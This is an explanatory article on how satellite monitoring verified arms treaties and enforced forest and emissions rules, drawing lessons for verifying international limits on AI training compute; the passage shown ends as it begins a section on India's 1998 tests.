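# Lessons from satellite monitoring of arms, forests and emissions for verifying AI agreements

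## How monitoring from a distance works and what it must detect

Remote sensing means measuring something from a distance, usually from a satellite or aircraft. States have used it since the 1960s to check arms treaties, and later to enforce forest law and trace greenhouse gas emissions. More recently, researchers have proposed using it to check international limits on artificial intelligence (AI), because the largest AI systems depend on buildings big enough to photograph from orbit. As of December 2026, no international agreement limiting AI training is in force, so claims about using satellites to verify one rest on tests of sensors at real data centers, analogies with older treaties and laws, or written proposals.

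### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a satellite image shows a new gap in a forest. Collecting the image and noticing the gap is monitoring. Verification happens when an official compares the location with the permits on file and concludes that the clearing was illegal. Enforcement happens when an agency fines the landowner and collects the money. *DETERing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2021) explains that Brazil's satellite alert system, DETER, does the monitoring and provides map coordinates that help the authorities target their response.

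Arms control has the same division of labor. Edward Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes verification as a judgment at the political level about whether a party is meeting an obligation. Inspectors under the main US-Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because the judgment may need evidence from every source, not only what one team saw on one day. Much of that other evidence comes from "national technical means", the treaties' term for a state's own satellites, seismographs and other sensors that work without entry to the other party's territory. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, notes that the treaties banned interference with these means and deliberately left them undefined. On-site inspections by foreign or international inspectors supplement them.

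Ifft also notes that an international body may know enough to say that a state has broken a rule, but should be careful about certifying that a state has kept one, because inspectors may have missed the relevant site or visited it at the wrong time. Satellite monitoring has the same limit. An image can be good evidence that a missile silo exists, but an image of an empty field doesn't rule out a silo somewhere else or at another time.

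### What the sensors measure

An optical sensor records reflected sunlight and produces images that look like photographs. Its spatial resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats anything finer than one meter as high resolution, and says that identifying the main features of a large data center requires a resolution of 50 centimeters. A commercial satellite with 31-centimeter pixels has been in orbit since 2014, according to *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (2021). Optical sensors need daylight and a clear sky.

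Radar satellites can take images at night and through most cloud because they send down their own microwaves and record the echo. The sharpest radar modes resolve about 25 centimeters, but each image then covers an area only a few kilometers across. Radar images also require different processing and interpretation skills from optical images.

Thermal infrared sensors detect the heat that objects give off, so they work at night, but thick cloud blocks them. Their images are also coarser than optical ones. The British company SatVu began routine commercial sales from a satellite with 3.5-meter resolution in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Thermal images can show whether a facility is in use, while an optical image of a finished building may look the same whether the machines inside are on or off. For example, a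 thermal image that SatVu (2025) published of a bitcoin-mining center in Texas shows activity at the cooling systems and electrical substations. That was a company demonstration at a known site, and finding an unknown site is harder.

Spectrometers split light into narrow bands. Methane and carbon dioxide each absorb particular wavelengths, so a dip in reflected sunlight at those wavelengths reveals the gas, and a sharp enough image shows the plume and its source. The first generations of satellites carrying these instruments had pixels kilometers wide. *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system* (Duren, Cusworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that they can only sometimes detect an individual methane source, and generally only one emitting more than 8 metric tons an hour. For Tanager-1, a newer satellite with 30-meter pixels, the paper predicts a detection limit of about 64 to 126 kilograms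 an hour under standard conditions.

NASA's *What is Remote Sensing?* describes the main obstacle to building one satellite that does everything. Finer detail usually means a narrower strip of ground on each pass, and so a longer wait (the revisit time) before the satellite covers the same place again. NASA's MODIS instrument, with pixels of 250 meters to a kilometer, returns every one or two days, while Landsat 8, with pixels of about 30 meters, takes 16 days. Operators can get around this trade-off by launching many satellites, and commercial fleets now offer several looks a day at some sites.

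Clouds lengthen the effective revisit time of every sensor except radar. If a satellite passes over a site every 16 days and half the passes are cloudy, it gets a usable image every 32 days on average, and much less often in a rainy season. This also affects enforcement on the ground. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, in *DETERring Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, found that cloud cover over the forest correlated with the number of environmental fines.

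### The detection threshold

The detection threshold is the smallest activity that a monitoring system can find or is designed to count. In optical images, detection depends mostly on an object's size and its contrast with the surroundings. In thermal images, it depends mostly on how much warmer the object is than its surroundings. For gases, it depends on the emission rate, the wind and the brightness of the ground.

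A detection threshold is the emission rate at which a satellite has a stated probability of detecting a source, so it can miss some emissions above the threshold and detect some below it. *Detection Limits of the GHGSat Constellation for Carbon Dioxide and Methane* (Strupler, Deslières and colleagues, 2025) gives a threshold of 102 kilograms of methane an hour for the satellites of GHGSat, a Canadian company. In a wind of 3 meters per second, a leak of that size has a 50% chance of being detected on each observation.

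Because a sensor has a detection threshold, a blank image does not show that emissions are zero. Duren and colleagues use the term "null detect" for a good view of a known source with no visible plume, and they take it to mean that the emission rate is below the sensor's limit. They also measure a system's completeness, the share of all emitters it can find, by multiplying three fractions: the share of emitters above the threshold, the share of territory covered, and the share caught given how often the satellites look. For example, a hypothetical system with fractions of 80%, 50% and 50% would find 20% of emitters. Raising the 80% to 100% with a better instrument would increase the total only to 25%.

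### Repeated looks

If one look has a probability q of detecting a violation, and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one detection in n looks is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each look independently has a 10% chance of detecting a target (q = 0.1), the chance of detecting it at least once in 12 looks is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. With 22 looks, it rises to 90%. So a weak sensor that returns often can have a good chance of detecting something that stays put, such as a building.

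This result depends heavily on the looks being independent. If one violating site in ten stands in the open and the other nine sit under cover that the sensor cannot penetrate, the average chance of detection per look is still 0.1. But 12 looks would find only the exposed tenth, and a thousand more would not find the rest.

A target that knows the schedule can produce the same result on purpose. Many imaging satellites pass over a given place at the same solar time on each cycle, so anyone who can track the orbit can predict the passes. If the target moves equipment indoors or shuts it down before each pass, q falls close to zero for every look at once. Short activities are especially easy to hide. If a satellite passes every 16 days, a four-day operation that starts at a random time has a one-in-four chance of overlapping with a pass, but one planned around the schedule can avoid the passes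 entirely.

Inspection theory draws on game theory as well as statistics because the inspected party can try to avoid detection. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, starts from an ordinary statistical test and adds an inspected party that can manipulate the data. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* studies how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections can catch an event soon after it happens when the other side chooses when to act. The inspector's best policy is to randomize when to inspect. A satellite cannot easily randomize its orbit, but its operator can vary where it points, add satellites in other orbits, or use aircraft and drones, whose movements are harder to predict.

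### False alarms

More observations and more sensitive instruments also produce more false alarms. If 5 of 10,000 candidate sites are violators, a monitoring system that flags 95% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites will flag about 5 violators and 100 innocent sites.

- True alerts: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, or about 5
- False alerts: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95, or about 100

Fewer than one alert in twenty is real, mainly because violators are rare. A 1% false-alarm rate across the many innocent sites produces more alerts than a 95% detection rate across the few violators. Repeated looks make this worse if a single alert is enough to flag a site. The formula for repeated looks also applies to false alarms, so 12 independent looks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 11% of innocent sites at least once, or about 1,100 sites.

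The usual remedy is a second check on the flagged sites. If it had the same error rates as the first check but unrelated errors, it would cut the 105 or so alerts to about 4.5 true ones and one false one. A second optical image may not meet that condition, because a large warehouse can resemble a data center from above and may mislead the same analyst again. A thermal image or a visit would be much more useful. Someone must also be willing to make about 105 accusations, or at least requests for access, to find five offenders.

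### When detection deters

Detection alone costs a violator nothing. The standard way to think about what does comes from the economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, who assumed that people offend when the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Becker's model has a single probability of conviction. For agreements between states it helps to break that probability up, because the process can stall at several points. A rule deters a violation if

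gain < P(detect) × P(act on it) × P(penalty is carried out) × penalty

where each probability assumes that the step before it has happened. Suppose that monitors detect 90% of violations, that governments act on 30% of those, and that they carry out 10% of the penalties they announce. These are illustrative values. The product is 0.027, so the penalty must be more than 37 times the gain.

| Detect | Act | Carry out | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
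| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 37 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7 |

Perfect satellites barely change the answer, because detection was already close to its maximum. Carrying out half of the penalties cuts the requirement by a factor of five. The case for better sensors would be far stronger if detection started at 0.1, so any assessment of a monitoring system should first establish which of the three factors is lowest. In arms control, there is reason to look beyond the sensors. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, concludes that success in raising and resolving compliance disputes often depends more on politics than on technology.

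The condition is crude because it assumes that the violator estimates the probabilities correctly, cares only about the average outcome, and measures gain and penalty in the same units, which is hard when the gain is military advantage. It also treats an unlikely, enormous penalty as equivalent to a likely, moderate one. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment affects offending more than changing its severity. If governments respond the same way, a penalty of 37 times the gain would deter less than the formula suggests.

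### What an AI agreement might limit

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers. Developers start with numbers that do nothing useful, then repeatedly run data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce that error. This whole computation is called a training run, as distinct from running the finished model for users. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it listed in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though newer models have probably passed that.

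Ordinary computers cannot do that much arithmetic in a reasonable time, so developers use specialized chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Nearly all the electricity these chips use turns into heat, which cooling equipment must remove. Overhead monitoring can look for signs of this power use and cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes one site in Memphis, Tennessee, which in August 2026 had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as a standard unit of computing capacity. That is roughly 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

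An agreement might limit the size of a data center, or of any connected group of chips. Proposals set very different limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban clusters above a set speed, 10^19 operations per second in one and 10^20 in the other. The table converts these limits into chips and power, using the draft treaty's figure of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 and the power ratio from Memphis. The results are rough because chips differ in efficiency.

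| Limit or site | H100-equivalents | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft treaty's covered cluster | 16 | 14 kilowatts |
| Ban above 10^19 operations per second | 10,000 | 9 megawatts |
| Smallest "hyperscale" data center | 59,000 | 50 megawatts |
| Ban above 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | 86 megawatts |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,100,000 | 946 megawatts |

"Hyperscale" here has the same meaning as in the Federation of American Scientists' study, which focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because their large footprint makes them easier to identify. The strictest limit in the table is several thousand times smaller than these sites.

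An agreement might instead limit the size of a training run. Four of the eight proposals set a ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The size of a run depends on the number of chips, their speed, and how long they work, so inspectors cannot determine it from a building's capacity alone. If chips achieve 40% of their top speed, a common assumption, the 50-megawatt site in the table would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 hours, less than the revisit time of many satellites, while sixteen H100s would need five years. Developers can also spread a run across several clusters, as Epoch AI notes, so that no single site accounts for the total. Existing national rules that use compute thresholds do not solve this problem, because they rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

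Either limit would apply both to sites a party has declared and to those it has not. At a declared site, monitors know where to point the sensor and can ask questions about what it records. To find undeclared sites, they have to search everywhere else, and even a low false-alarm rate can then produce many false alerts. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings or stand in cities, without the features that distinguish a hyperscale campus. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about as much power as a few electric ovens. If monitors searched a million buildings that could hold such a cluster, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alerts.

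## Counting missiles from orbit, 1960 to 1991

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They disagreed about how often foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three visits a year. In a joint letter, President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan asked for seven, down from about twenty (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). The treaty that followed in August provided for no inspections and left underground tests legal. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers from orbit, and that year they agreed to limit their missiles, again without inspections.

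### Three inspections or seven

Underground tests were harder to verify than atmospheric ones. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a 1958 conference at which Western and Soviet experts concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. But seismograph readings were not always enough to distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some tremors would stay unexplained unless someone inspected the site.

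The early American figure of 20 visits a year came from a plan to sample 20% of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. The table shows inspectors' chance of catching at least one secret test in a year, assuming that they pick among 100 events at random and that visiting the site of a test always exposes it.

| Inspections a year | If there is one secret test | If there are ten |
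| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better by visiting the most suspicious events first. Still, on these assumptions, seven visits would have a much better chance than three of catching a series of tests, though neither number would have much chance of catching a single test. The figure of 100 was also uncertain. In 1959 the United States produced data suggesting that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, but Burr and Montford note that this turned out to be wrong.

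Neither side got its final number from a calculation like this. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Kennedy's administration treated eight to ten visits as enough to deter cheating, but Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviets offered three visits in 1960, none in late 1961, when Moscow said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies," and later two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

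A compromise of five inspections probably would not have produced a comprehensive ban. The two sides had not agreed on how an inspection would work, or on whether to settle that before the number. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a comprehensive treaty. On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. The American and British envoys then settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, which needed no on-site inspections, and underground testing became routine.

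### What Corona changed

Meanwhile, American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory without Soviet consent since 1956. Soviet radar tracked them from the first flight, and in May 1960 Soviet forces shot one down. That August the United States flew the first successful mission of Corona, a secret satellite program. The NRO's *CORONA*, a history from the US agency that operates spy satellites, counts twelve failed missions before this one. The satellite took photographs on film and dropped the film in a capsule, which an airplane caught in midair. The mission covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory and brought back more film than the whole U-2 program had up to then.

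The early pictures had a resolution of about 40 feet, which was enough to change the American view of Soviet strength. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the new estimate as 10 to 25 launchers. Analysts had learned what to look for from Soviet test ranges, where the installations closely resembled launch sites in the field.

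The agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and the estimate's upper figure of 25 allowed for sites nobody had found. Of the five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two were in places analysts had not suspected. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and put the force at about 50 launchers.

Coverage improved over the decade, and resolution had improved to 5 feet by 1967. In a volume of declassified documents, the CIA (1995) credits Corona with photographing every Soviet launch complex for medium-range, intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles. Corona also photographed the Severodvinsk shipyard, so analysts could count each new class of missile submarine at launch and follow it to its base. Its photographs also revealed the first radars and interceptor sites of the Soviet missile defense program.

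These were all large and slow to build. The 1961 estimate treated 18 months as a fast schedule for bringing an ICBM complex into service. Corona flew 145 missions in almost 12 years, or about one a month, so it would have had about 18 chances to photograph a complex under construction. Even if clouds and malfunctions cut the chance of a usable picture to 20% per mission, the chance of getting at least one in 18 missions would be 98%.

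### Launchers, submarines and radars

The United States launched its last Corona satellite on May 25, 1972, when newer, still secret satellites were already in use. The next day President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, restricted defenses against long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), often called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced both documents, froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

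The Interim Agreement set its limits in launchers, meaning silos or pads on land and tubes on submarines. Neither side could start building more fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. The Department of State (1972) gave these totals as 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including launchers under construction, in its letter submitting the agreements to Nixon. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 modern missile submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62.

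The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas, later cut to one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. It also restricted large radars, because a nationwide missile defense would need them and they are hard to hide. A phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, can track many incoming objects. The two governments agreed not to deploy such radars above a certain power and antenna size, except in permitted places or for purposes such as tracking satellites.

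Neither agreement capped warheads. By 1972 the United States was fitting missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. A silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or three. In its letter to Nixon, the Department of State wrote that the United States could go on converting its launchers for two MIRVed missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon. An American missile submarine had 16 tubes on average, and the United States tested Poseidon with up to 14 warheads. So a converted submarine could in principle carry 224 warheads and still count as 16 launchers.

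Most research was also unrestricted, though the ABM Treaty barred each side from developing or testing missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. A satellite was unlikely to detect early laboratory work on such a system, but it might detect a field test.

### Legal protection for the satellites

A satellite can check a freeze on silos only if the other side doesn't interfere with the satellite or cover the silos. Both 1972 agreements addressed this in the same words. Each party would use its own national technical means to check compliance, consistent with international law. Neither would interfere with the other's means, which the Department of State read as ruling out interference with a satellite in orbit. They also agreed not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification.

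The concealment rule had a sizable exception, since neither side had to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A shipyard that already worked under cover could therefore continue to do so. American negotiators seem to have worried about this, because six days before the signing they put on record that it was important to apply the rule to the fitting out and berthing of submarines.

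The US government did not acknowledge using satellites for intelligence until 1978, when President Carter announced that they helped verify arms treaties. Before then, the vague phrase "national technical means" had let the US and Soviet governments protect satellites in a public treaty without naming them.

The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. Either government could ask about ambiguous activities, such as those seen in its satellite images, and the other could volunteer information to explain them. The commission could not declare a violation or impose a penalty. If talks failed, a party could protest, or withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy.

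This worked reasonably well for unclear cases. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the United States repeatedly questioned Soviet compliance during the treaty's first fifteen years, mostly over ambiguous parts of the text. The two governments worked out agreed statements on points such as what counted as testing a radar or missile "in ABM mode."

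### Counting what a satellite can't see

By the late 1970s both countries had MIRVs, and negotiators wanted to limit them without opening up missiles. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), or SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed but the United States never ratified, relied on counting rules. These rules assign a number to a whole type of weapon, regardless of what any one weapon contains.

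Under SALT II, if a party had ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. If it had tested a type of launcher with such a missile, every launcher of that type counted too. Sensors couldn't detect from a distance whether a missile in a silo carried MIRVs, but they could often detect whether its type had been tested with them, so the rule based the count on flight tests.

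Counting from orbit meant deliberately overcounting some missiles. SALT II counted every ICBM launcher around two Soviet towns, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a launcher of MIRVed missiles. A declassified US estimate on The Black Vault, a document archive, had put 120 SS-11 launchers there in 1972. SALT II does not list the SS-11 as a MIRVed missile. If those launchers still held SS-11s in 1979, the rule would have used up about 15% of the Soviet allowance of 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers on missiles without MIRVs.

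A party could avoid overcounting by making the exempt version look different from above. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, which NATO called Bisons, as aerial tankers. Other Bisons were heavy bombers and counted toward SALT II's limits. The treaty required the Soviet Union to give the tankers "functionally related observable differences" within six months of its entry into force. These differences had to show that the plane could not perform a bomber's mission, so repainting the planes was not enough. Satellites or other national technical means also had to be able to verify the differences.

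Some limits were close to the smallest differences that cameras could measure. SALT II let a party enlarge a silo's internal volume by 32%. If the depth stays the same, the diameter can grow by about 15%, since 1.15 squared is about 1.32. For a silo 4 meters wide, that is 60 centimeters, much less than the 5 feet (1.5 meters) that Corona's best camera could resolve. Analysts would have needed sharper images or other evidence, such as a clear view of the silo during construction.

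### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

Missiles on test flights radio measurements of their performance to engineers on the ground. Other countries can intercept these signals, called telemetry. They mattered to SALT II because the treaty allowed each side only one new type of ICBM. A missile counted as new if, for example, its length, diameter, launch weight or payload capacity differed by more than 5% from those of existing types. A photograph may be enough to measure length, but telemetry is a much better guide to weight and payload.

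A testing country can hide this evidence by encrypting its telemetry, much as it could hide a silo under a roof, so SALT II dealt with encryption under its ban on concealment. Each side could encrypt telemetry except when doing so impeded verification. The treaty did not specify which measurements verification needed, which left room for dispute. A government that complained about a missing signal also risked revealing what it had been able to intercept before. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of violating the clause. START I, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, banned most telemetry encryption and required each side to hand over recordings of its test flights.

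### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The best-known violation of the period was a very large radar built in a country's interior. Early-warning radars watch for incoming missiles, and the ABM Treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of a country, facing outward. A radar in the interior could help direct interceptors against missiles heading for nearby targets, so a radar's location roughly indicated what it might be used for.

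In the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted a radar to cover a gap to the northeast in its warning system. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) explains the choice of site, drawing on two former Soviet experts, Savel'yev and Detinov. A legal site such as Noril'sk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for the project. Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior, was much cheaper, and Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose it. Their cover story was that the radar tracked objects in space. The story was clever because the two governments had exempted space-tracking radars from the limit on large phased arrays.

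The United States spotted the radar in 1983 and promptly called it a violation. It stood almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Satellite images could show the radar's location and the direction its antenna faced, but analysts had to infer its purpose, and Moscow maintained its explanation for six years.

In an internal note of December 24, 1986, held by the National Security Archive, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into Soviet territory. Another internal paper, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, also held by the Archive, answered the American charge by pointing to a new US radar at Thule, in Greenland. This objection had some basis, because a 1972 State Department letter had said that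 the treaty barred new early-warning radars in third countries. However, the letter allowed existing ones, and Thule was already a radar site.

American complaints through the commission did not persuade the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar. In a statement of August 31, 1988, the United States said it had pressed for this for more than five years, both in the commission and through other diplomatic channels (Federation of American Scientists, 1988). The accusation gained credibility when prominent supporters of arms control, who had no wish to discredit the treaty, publicly criticized the Soviet position. They included Gerard Smith, who had led the American side in the 1972 talks, and former Defense Secretary Robert McNamara.

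Under Mikhail Gorbachev, Moscow tried to end the dispute by proposing that an international staff run the radar. In October 1988 it stopped construction and turned the site over to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but Washington still insisted on complete destruction. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador complained that the dispute had become a matter of "face" for both sides. American officials considered ways to ease the embarrassment. A memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, the Office of the Historian's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, suggested that the Soviets might dismantle the radar, salvage part of their investment for other uses, and join the United States in a statement on the ABM Treaty.

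In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Shultz's successor, James Baker, that the Soviet Union had built an early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk to save money and trouble, and would dismantle it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that he said so publicly in an October speech, calling the radar "an open violation." Dismantling had only just begun in late May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The Soviet Union took six years after the radar's discovery to admit the violation, and nearly seven to start dismantling it.

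The American refusal to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the unfinished radar stood seems to have worked, because Gorbachev wanted that treaty. The Soviet government also had a second incentive. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* pointed out that the violation had helped Reagan argue for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a large missile defense program, and that admitting it took this argument away. Because Katayev had conceded the legal point nearly three years before the government did, it's hard to separate the effect of these pressures from that of the change of leadership, and better images would have added very little.

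### Why inspectors came back

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. A total ban is harder to check from orbit than a ceiling in the hundreds, because a single hidden missile violates it. Many of these missiles also traveled on trucks and could fit inside ordinary-looking buildings. The first stage of the SS-20, a banned Soviet missile, closely resembled that of the SS-25, which was legal, so even a clear picture of a stage leaving a factory might not show which missile it belonged to.

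The treaty therefore required each side to declare how many missiles it had and where they were, and to let inspectors check. After initial inspections to confirm these declarations, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. The United States had asked for 20 inspections a year in 1960, but Moscow had refused. Each side could also station inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's missile plants to check what came out.

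START I, signed in July 1991, extended inspection to the long-range forces that SALT had left to satellites. It limited warheads, but still counted them by assigning a number to each type of missile. To check that number, each side could make up to 10 inspections a year to choose a missile and count the warheads under its nose cone, while covers hid their design. Each side could also make up to 15 inspections a year to check declared data at bases and other facilities, and the treaty provided for several other kinds of visit. Satellites remained useful for choosing where to inspect and for watching sites between visits.

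Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sees this as part of a pattern in which every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. Here, the two governments accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for the more important long-range ones. The sequence fits the idea that early inspections made later ones easier to accept, but doesn't prove it, because relations were also improving fast.

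### Did satellites make the treaties possible?

Ulrich and colleagues write that American monitoring capabilities, notably satellites, made arms control agreements possible. The contrast between 1963 and 1972 supports this. In 1963 the superpowers could not agree on a handful of on-site inspections to check a comprehensive test ban, but in 1972 they accepted limits on thousands of launchers without any inspections. The Senate probably would not have approved the 1972 agreements if American estimates of the Soviet missile force had still been guesswork, as they were before Corona.

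A less flattering reading is that negotiators limited only what satellites could see. The main evidence is that the treaties left out warheads, which was a serious omission. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that the Interim Agreement placed only modest limits on strategic missiles. The Soviet Union had 2,348 launchers and the United States had 1,710, but the United States had more warheads and was already adding MIRVs.

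Visibility does not explain all of the choices. Heavy bombers are easy to see on a runway, and US intelligence had a count of Soviet bombers and tankers in 1972, yet the Interim Agreement left out bombers, in which the United States had an advantage. The United States proposed banning mobile ICBMs, which are much harder to count, but dropped the proposal to get the agreement signed. The launcher freeze required the United States to give up little. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (May 1972) says that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers and that the Soviets may not have intended to build more either.

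So satellites let governments agree to limit large, slow-to-build objects without admitting foreign inspectors. Within that range, governments picked the limits that suited them. Satellites don't explain the later move to inspections either, since the United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites for 27 years when the INF Treaty was signed. Inspections became possible because Gorbachev, unlike Khrushchev, was willing to let inspectors see what was there.

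## What satellites missed and why inspectors were added, 1991 to 2026

Under the INF Treaty and START I, inspectors visited sites that the other side had declared. International nuclear inspectors worked in much the same way, and the aftermath of the Gulf War in 1991 showed how much they could miss. Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons program, even though inspectors visited the country regularly and American satellites could photograph some of the program's buildings.

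### Iraq's unfenced enrichment plant

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise mainly by auditing the uranium and plutonium that each state declares. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of enough material for a single bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For the most sensitive materials, Baker reports, they measure enough containers to have a 90 to 95% chance of detecting such a loss. But Iraq didn't declare its weapons work, some of which went on in buildings next to the ones that inspectors audited.

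A uranium bomb needs a high share of the isotope U-235, and raising that share is called enrichment. Western analysts were looking mainly for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iraq put much of its effort into an older method, which separates the isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used it for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it, partly because it needed so much electricity. Iraq's main plant of this kind, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had no security fence, and a buried cable brought its power from a substation several kilometers away. Analysts expected a secret enrichment plant to have a fence and heavy power lines, so they did not recognize this one.

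After the war, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programs and gave inspectors much wider access than the NPT did. In June 1991, inspectors acting on American intelligence caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment program within weeks.

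### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and producing germ weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons program, largely through Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines and employed tens of thousands of people.

Sharper satellite images would have helped very little in detecting biological weapons production, because the tanks that grow anthrax for a weapon are much like those that grow bacteria for a vaccine, and both stand indoors. A few sites did look suspicious from above, including an open-air test range on an island in the Aral Sea. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and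 satellite images could not settle the question.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. He told American and British experts where to go, and they visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, such as a chamber for testing explosions, but their hosts denied that it had anything to do with weapons. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

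### India's test preparations

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 broke no treaty, because India had joined neither the NPT nor the treaty banning all nuclear tests. But they are one of the best examples of a government preparing for satellites it knew would pass overhead.

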